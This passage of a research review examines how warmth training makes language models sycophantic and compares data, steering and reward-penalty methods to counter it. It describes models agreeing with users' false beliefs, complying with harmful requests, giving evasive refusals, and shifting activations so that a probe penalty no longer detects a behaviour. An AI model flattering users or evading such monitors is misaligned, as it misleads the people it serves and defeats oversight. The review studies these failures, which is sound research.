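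The third experiment used 1,000 mental-health conversations and compared just two conditions, ordinary warmth training and paired training. Paired training was safer in all eight comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant after correction. Llama's rate of compliance with direct requests was 34% after paired training, compared with 61% after ordinary warmth training. SmolLM3's was 8% compared with 25%. Qwen's was 66% compared with 74%, but both were higher than its 51% before any training.

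### What the comparison leaves out

The second experiment covers three of six possible combinations of users and replies:

| Users | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm, calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | No | Yes | No |
| Disagreeable | Yes | No | Yes |

No two of the trained combinations differ only in their users, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of disagreeable users, which is central to the hypothesis. The models trained with disagreeable users alone may have been safer only because they learned from ChatGPT's original replies. Training on the unaltered conversations, the control that Shi and colleagues added to the Oxford design, would have tested this.

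The original replies could easily matter, because some of them are probably refusals. Cheung and Yang describe their source data as free of explicit refusals, but they balanced it by type of query, and refusals are one of the six types in the Oxford procedure. The scoring also counts a reply to a direct request as compliance if it contains none of about 30 stock expressions such as "I cannot". A model trained on ChatGPT's original refusals would tend to use those expressions, while one trained on warmer rewrites might decline in other words and be scored as complying.

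The paired data has another advantage, because GPT-4o's instructions for rewriting the replies included "refuse harmful requests when needed", and the ordinary warmth instructions contain nothing similar. Some of the safety gain may come simply from training in refusal. If the source contained no harmful requests, that instruction would have had little effect, but then the data would hardly pair warmth with limits, as in the example where the blunt user asks for a message to a landlord and still gets one.

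Some of the refusals are also poor examples of setting a limit. In one of the paper's examples, the paired model answers a violent request by saying it isn't sure what the user means and offering to help if the user explains. In another, it says it is not an expert in the field. In a five-turn conversation that built up to a harmful request, it gave much the same introductory description in every turn. These replies are safer than compliance, but a user would learn little from them about what the model won't do or why.

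### The angle between warmth and compliance

Cheung and Yang also looked for a geometric explanation, in which the directions for warmth and compliance overlap and better data reduces the overlap. They estimated both directions as differences in means before and after training, then averaged the absolute cosine between them across layers, using only the middle half of the values.

| Model | No training | Ordinary warmth | Paired |
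|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Paired training gave a lower cosine than ordinary warmth training in three of the four models, a result Cheung and Yang call suggestive. But ordinary warmth training also lowered the cosine in every model, and two of them became more willing to comply with direct requests. SmolLM3's cosine fell from 0.049 to 0.021 while its compliance rose by 14 points.

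The starting angles are no better at predicting the effects of warmth training. SmolLM3, with a cosine of 0.049, should have been nearly unaffected. Llama, with a cosine of 0.846, should have become more compliant. It had little room to do so, but its compliance fell by 39 points. After training, the two versions of Llama had almost the same cosine, yet one complied with twice as many direct requests as the other.

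Differences this small are also close to what chance would produce. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's activations, averages about 0.012 in magnitude, so a change from 0.029 to 0.026 means very little. Ignoring the sign is also a problem, because a negative cosine would mean that warmth reduces compliance.

It is also unclear what the directions represent. The warm examples are replies to people seeking emotional support, while the neutral ones are on unemotional topics, so the "warmth" direction may partly represent the difference in topic. For the compliance direction, Cheung and Yang compared 100 harmful requests that the untrained Llama had answered with 54 that it had refused. They used the same labels for all four models, so Qwen's compliance direction may have little to do with what Qwen itself would refuse. They did not steer along either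 direction to check what it represents.

### Complying is not agreeing

Even a perfect result on harmful requests wouldn't show whether a model corrects false beliefs. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful, but to correct someone it has to know that a claim is false and say so. The woman who thinks antibiotics will cure her flu isn't asking for anything a safety test would flag, so a model could pass the test and still tell her she is right. Evasive replies can also pass a refusal test, but answering her with "I'm not sure what you mean by antibiotics" wouldn't correct her mistake.

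Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford found that their warm models agreed with more false beliefs but refused harmful requests about as often as the original models. Cheung and Yang's ordinary warmth training, however, weakened refusals in two models, perhaps because they trained more intensively, with a learning rate 20 times as high as the one the Oxford team used for its open models.

Training on calming replies to disagreeable users might even increase sycophancy. An assistant that learns to be "non-confrontational" with a hostile user could also learn to drop a correct answer when the user objects. The rewriting instructions warn against sycophantic agreement only with "unsafe or manipulative framing", which doesn't cover a user's sincere mistake about antibiotics.

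Endorsing a false belief and encouraging harm overlap when the belief leads to danger. The barista in Aquilina and colleagues' simulation believed that talking to the chatbot replaced eating, so endorsing the belief also meant encouraging harm. Training a model to refuse warmly might help in such cases, but it probably wouldn't help much when the false belief is harmless.

### A dataset of warm corrections

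The equivalent dataset for beliefs would pair false claims from distressed users with replies that comfort the user and correct the claim. It would also need examples of distressed users who are right, because otherwise a model could learn to contradict anyone who sounds upset, replacing one accidental link between mood and agreement with another. Examples of calm users, some right and some wrong, would show that the answer should depend on the facts, whatever the user's mood.

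A developer could expand any of three existing sources into training data. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects patients' questions containing false assumptions that physicians corrected or redirected in their answers. Pulipaka and colleagues have pairs of replies that share a warm opening, and Ogasawara and colleagues' steering dataset includes very warm contradictions.

Pairs with a shared opening would suit direct preference optimization. Let s be a comforting opening, c the correction in the preferred reply and g the agreement in the rejected one. The training compares

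log π(s, c) − log π(s, g) = log π(c after s) − log π(g after s),

where π is the model's probability of writing the text. The opening cancels out, so the training acts only on whether the model corrects or agrees once it has offered comfort. It doesn't directly teach the model to offer comfort in the first place.

A variant of this method could do both. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models for therapy with autistic children on 912 pairs of replies that differ by small edits. In the rejected reply, they gave extra weight to the words that differ and a reduced weight, a, to the words both replies share. For pairs that share a warm opening s, this would leave (1 − a) log π(s) in the comparison, so training would also make the opening more likely. In their own tests, an expert judged 89% to 93% of the replies free of sycophancy, up from 57% to 65% before the preference training.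 But those replies are deliberately neutral, because the therapy avoids reinforcing a child's mistakes with praise or warmth.

Consistency training would need a similar change. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) adds a user's wrong preference to a question and trains the model to answer as it would have without that preference. If the user's message also expressed distress, this training could teach the model to ignore the distress as well as the false claim. A better target would keep the factual answer and also acknowledge the feeling.

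### Agreement without visible examples

Filling the gaps in the data may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn sycophancy from preference data that contains no obvious examples of it. OLMo-3-7B's rate of giving up a correct answer under pressure rose from 12% to 32% after preference training. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement.

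The sycophancy came from the models that had written the replies. A large, sycophantic model wrote many of the preferred ones, and a small model that rarely gave way wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected labels produced 0.6%. Across 15 trained models, the result closely followed

log(sycophancy of the preferred writer / sycophancy of the rejected writer),

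which explained 76% of the variation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also failed to locate the signal in OLMo 3's training data. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

This is evidence against a simple version of the co-occurrence explanation, in which a model learns to agree only from examples of agreement. It also suggests that if one model writes a dataset's warm corrections and a less sycophantic model writes the rejected replies, training could pass on the first model's sycophancy along with its warmth. Using the same model for both should avoid most of this risk. Cheung and Yang's method carries less of this risk because ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies raised sycophancy less than half as much as preference training did.

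Earlier stages of training matter too. Yang and colleagues found that three families of open models scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy before preference training as they did afterwards. In OLMo 3, preference training raised their measure of giving way under pushback only from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used maths and medical questions with escalating objections, while Blank and colleagues challenged answers to multiple-choice questions once, which may explain why their results differ. Developers would be wise to include warm corrections both before and during preference training.

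### Who has trained on something similar

No published study appears to have trained a model on comforting corrections of false beliefs and then scored comfort and agreement separately. *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (2023) did something related, training a model to refute false claims about COVID-19 vaccines politely and with evidence. But politeness is much less than emotional validation, and the people posting those claims weren't necessarily distressed. Shi and colleagues' adaptive data contains both firm and warm replies, but for different kinds of prompt.

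OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the closest match. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies, and OpenAI taught its models to respond with empathy without affirming delusional beliefs. In its example, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear, then tells him, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts."

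The share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. But the standards cover several behaviours, so the figure doesn't measure how often a reply both comforted and corrected the user. OpenAI also reports no comparison between training with and without the warm corrections.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training aimed at a related problem, sycophancy when people push back. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. Anthropic suspects that Claude has trouble staying neutral under pressure because it is trained for empathy and hears only one side of the story. For the training, Anthropic created synthetic conversations about relationships based on the ways people push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of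 Claude graded them against Anthropic's principles.

Like Cheung and Yang's data, Anthropic's new training conversations include difficult users, whom ordinary data may lack. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects. But much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new data. Anthropic measured whether replies were frank, firm and proportionate in their praise, but not whether they stayed warm.

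A test of medical diagnosis by language models could help fill that gap. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) simulate patients who insist on a diagnosis without offering new symptoms, including an anxious one who has been reading online forums. Across nine models and four kinds of patient, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time. Some of the simulated patients are right, so the test would also catch a model that had learned to contradict every anxious patient. The test scores only the diagnosis, so a researcher would have to add a separate score for whether the model acknowledged the patient's fear.

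## Using directions to control what training changes

Training examples that teach warmth may also teach agreement. A developer could rewrite those examples, as Cheung and Yang did, or use a sycophancy direction to limit what the model learns from them. Researchers have reduced sycophancy either by adding such a direction to a model's activations during fine-tuning or by penalising it during reward training. Nobody seems to have published a test of either method on warmth training.

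### From a description to a direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the difference-in-means method. A researcher names a trait and briefly describes it, and the pipeline writes prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the difference in means gives a direction that Anthropic calls a persona vector.

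To measure how far fine-tuning moves a model along the vector, a researcher scales the vector to length 1, calls it v, and compares the model's average activations before and after:

shift = (mean h after − mean h before) · v.

A similar calculation can flag training examples in advance. It compares the reply in the training data with the reply the model would have written to the same prompt:

projection difference = (h for the training reply − h for the model's own reply) · v.

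Anthropic tried this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection differences for sycophancy became more sycophantic than models trained on random examples, and the lowest-scoring examples usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out examples that openly showed the trait.

The vector may also respond to warmth. Anthropic describes the trait as "insincere flattery", and the flagged examples included requests for romantic roleplay, which are affectionate but contain few factual claims. The prompts may also contribute to this. A Stanford student's course project used the same method on Qwen2.5-7B, and one of its five sycophantic prompts told the model to "make the user feel validated about their views and opinions".

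A developer who filtered warmth data with such a vector could lose the best examples, which are warm corrections. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is warmth and the second is agreement. If a cold correction scores 0, a warm correction scores 0.6 and a cold reply that agrees scores 0.8. A filter that removes everything above 0.5 would remove both of the higher-scoring replies.

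### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This sounds backwards, but the vector does some of the work that the weights would otherwise have to learn. Suppose the model must move by t along the sycophancy vector to fit the training replies. The researcher adds an amount α, and training changes the weights to supply the remainder, d:

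d = t − α.

Once the researcher stops adding the vector after training, only d remains. Without steering during training, d equals t, so the model learns all the sycophancy in the data. If α equals t, it learns none. If α is larger than t, d is negative and the model ends up less sycophantic than it was before training.

A result in Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) fits that last case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct medical advice, which doesn't teach sycophancy, so t was close to zero. Preventative steering still lowered the model's sycophancy score from its starting level to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU.

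Steering works less well when the training data is strongly sycophantic. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) trained three models on data designed to produce either sycophancy or hallucination (making up information). Without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% on the trait they had learned. With the strongest steering, sycophancy was 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain some of the difference.

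General ability, as measured by MMLU scores, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as Tang and colleagues increased the steering. Refusals changed more, sometimes for the worse. With sycophancy steering, Llama's compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance with another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with that second set rose from 42% to 59%. These figures come from one training run per setting.

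MMLU also doesn't measure whether the model still learned what the data was meant to teach. Chen and Arditi tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 recent facts, which also made the model hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Steering after training instead left accuracy at 37%.

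Chen and Arditi argue that learning a new fact and making one up both require the model to state something unfamiliar. The hallucination vector may therefore include part of what the model needs to learn the facts, which would explain the missing 14 points.

### If the sycophancy vector is partly warm

Warmth training could lose some of its intended effect in the same way. This is an untested inference, but Llama 2 became much colder when Ogasawara and colleagues subtracted its sycophancy vector.

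If the model must move 4 units towards warmth and 2 towards agreement to fit the warm examples, adding 2.5 units of the earlier vector (0.6, 0.8) supplies 1.5 units of warmth and 2 of agreement. The weights then learn no agreement, but they also learn only the remaining 2.5 units of warmth.

The developer should therefore remove the warmth component from the sycophancy vector before training. This leaves (0, 1), and adding 2 units of it supplies all the agreement without adding warmth. The table compares the options.

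| Vector added during training | Amount added | Warmth learned | Agreement learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sycophancy as extracted, (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sycophancy with pure warmth removed, (0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sycophancy with a mixed "warmth" direction removed, (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the warmth direction includes some agreement, at (0.8, 0.6). Removing it from the sycophancy vector and rescaling the result leaves a vector that points towards agreement and coldness. Training compensates for the added coldness, and the model ends up warmer than its examples. To avoid this, the warmth direction should come from replies that differ in tone but agree with the user equally, such as those in Ogasawara and colleagues' dataset.

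If the agreement part covers agreement with true claims as well as false ones, preventative steering could teach the model to contradict users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate direction for sycophantic agreement would be a better starting point than a direction for agreement in general.

The arithmetic is only approximate, because the effects won't add exactly and training won't fit the examples exactly. A direct test would repeat the Oxford warmth training once each with the extracted vector, the cleaned vector and a random vector of the same size, then score warmth and agreement separately.

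### Penalising a probe's score

In reward training, a developer can subtract a sycophancy score from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the activations of a reward model, the network that predicts which replies people will prefer. If R is the original reward and S the probe's score, the new reward is

R − λS.

They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward. Then they gave another model poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, had it write up to 32 pieces of feedback on each, and used the reward to pick the best. GPT-4 judged whether the user's claim made the feedback more positive. As the number of candidates grew, the original reward widened the gap in positivity between feedback on liked and disliked poems, while the penalised reward narrowed it.

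A model equally cold about every poem would have no gap, so this test can't detect a loss of warmth. If the probe's score rises with warmth, the penalty could also favour a cold correction over an equally accurate warm one.

Papadatos and Freedman selected among finished replies and didn't train the model that wrote them. Training against a probe carries another risk, because the model can change its activations until the probe no longer detects the behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) adds a probe's score to the fine-tuning loss and keeps the probe fixed, so in principle it has this weakness. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports that a penalised concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a form that no linear probe can detect. In most of its experiments, a newly trained linear probe could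 still find the concept.

For sycophancy, that study penalises reliance on a concept instead of its presence. During preference training, let m be the margin by which the model favours one reply over another. The penalty depends on how much m changes when the activation moves along the sycophancy direction v:

loss = preference loss + λ × (effect of v on m)².

The model can still represent agreement, but agreement should no longer make it favour a reply. This method reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data, and the models kept their general abilities. Changing the data or the loss alone had failed.

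The same approach might suit warmth training, since a warm tone could still count in a reply's favour. But the direction would have to be clean. If m rises by p for each unit of warmth and q for each unit of agreement, the penalty for the mixed vector (0.6, 0.8) disappears when

0.6p + 0.8q = 0.

If a model still favours warmth, with p = 1, q would then have to be −0.75, so the model would penalise agreement even where the user was right.

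### A judge and a vector that disagreed

The Stanford student's project shows how a penalty can go wrong. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on two-choice science questions where the user always stated the wrong answer. One reward counted only correct answers. Another also subtracted a language model's 0-to-100 rating of how far the reply deferred to the user's belief. A third also penalised the reply's projection on the sycophancy vector. The table shows the changes from the original model on 200 new questions.

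| Reward | Correct answers (points) | Judge's deference rating | Projection on the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +3.5 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness and judge, first run | +5.0 | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Correctness and judge, second run | +8.0 | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Correctness, judge and vector | +0.5 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

With the judge's penalty, the replies became less deferential according to the judge but slightly more sycophantic according to the vector. With both penalties, the projection onto the vector fell by more than one standard deviation (2.22), while the change in the judge's rating was too small to distinguish from zero. The weighting of the two penalties explains much of this difference. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation earned as much reward as lowering the judge's rating from 100 to 0, so training concentrated on the projection.

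The two measures may also have tracked different things. The judge rated only the reply's stance towards the user's belief, but the vector came from prompts that also asked for flattery and validation. With both penalties, the model could have lowered its projection by dropping friendly phrases without deferring any less. About 73% of the drop in projection came from the wording of the replies, which fits this explanation, but the student didn't measure tone.

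This was a small experiment with one model, one task and one choice of weights. Only the reward with the judge's penalty had a second run, and its effect on the projection was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Other weights might have lowered both measures.

### Rewarding tone and truth together

Some proposed penalties would discourage warmth. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests a "sycophancy penalty" for replies whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's. That could penalise the warm correction to the woman with flu, because it acknowledges her fear, but not the cold reply that says antibiotics will cure her. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) is better targeted, with separate rewards for resisting pressure and following the evidence. But its penalty for agreement also covers flattery, and none of its four components rewards comfort.

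*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* counts agreement as sycophantic only when the prompt implies something false. A penalty based on that definition would not discourage sympathy or genuine agreement, but someone would have to label which prompts contain false claims. Shi and colleagues recommend testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together, which their own reward did only loosely.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, offer a method that a developer could adapt. They steer a model by different amounts β while it writes practice replies, and reward each reply by

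correctness + αβ,

where α sets the value of the steered trait. The model then learns to write the high-scoring replies without steering. If a correct answer earns 1 and α is 1, a warm correct reply with β = 0.3 would earn 1.3, and a warm wrong one only 0.3. The method worked for traits such as expertise and resistance to misleading context, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. But *VSPO* didn't test warmth, and its bonus depends on how strongly the model was steered, not on how warm the reply sounds.

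The closest test of a joint reward is on personal advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) first trained OLMo-3-7B on its own replies, chosen to match the approach of human advisers. They then used reinforcement learning, with the average of five ratings as the reward: fitting tone, understanding of the situation, truthfulness, low harm and lack of padding. The trained model pushed back in 51.0% of the cases that called for it, compared with 16% for the original model in their steering tests.

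The model also became less validating. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional validation fell from 4.36 to 3.57 and acceptance of the user's framing fell from 4.68 to 3.92, so the reward lowered both by about the same amount. Some of the lost validation may have been excessive, since the original model reassured users in about three-quarters of its replies and the reward favoured a fitting tone rather than a warm one. Human raters saw little change in tone. They expected the new model's advice to be more helpful in the long term 56.3% of the time, but also rated it as slightly more harmful.

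Steering alone did much less. When Kumar and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy persona vector from the original model, warranted pushback rose only from 16% to 20%, so making a model less sycophantic evidently doesn't teach it to disagree well. A direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised warranted pushback to 39%, but unwarranted pushback also rose from 1% to 5%.

A reward can also increase endorsement without increasing emotional validation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users had a hidden goal of being told they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users and tested the model on Reddit posts whose authors had been judged at fault by readers.

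When training included no validation-seeking users, the trained model cleared authors who were at fault in 34% to 36% of cases, compared with 34% before training. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these users raised the rate by 3 to 4 points. Endorsement of authors who were not at fault rose too, so the model could still tell the two groups apart but had become more willing to side with both.

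ELEPHANT's validation score rose by at most 0.018 in the trained Qwen models and fell in some. This is good evidence that training can increase endorsement while leaving emotional validation almost unchanged. It doesn't establish the reverse, because the models trained without validation-seekers didn't clearly become more empathetic either. Asking for honesty only slightly reduced the effect of training with validation-seekers, which raised endorsement of at-fault authors by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong and by 13 points when they made no request.
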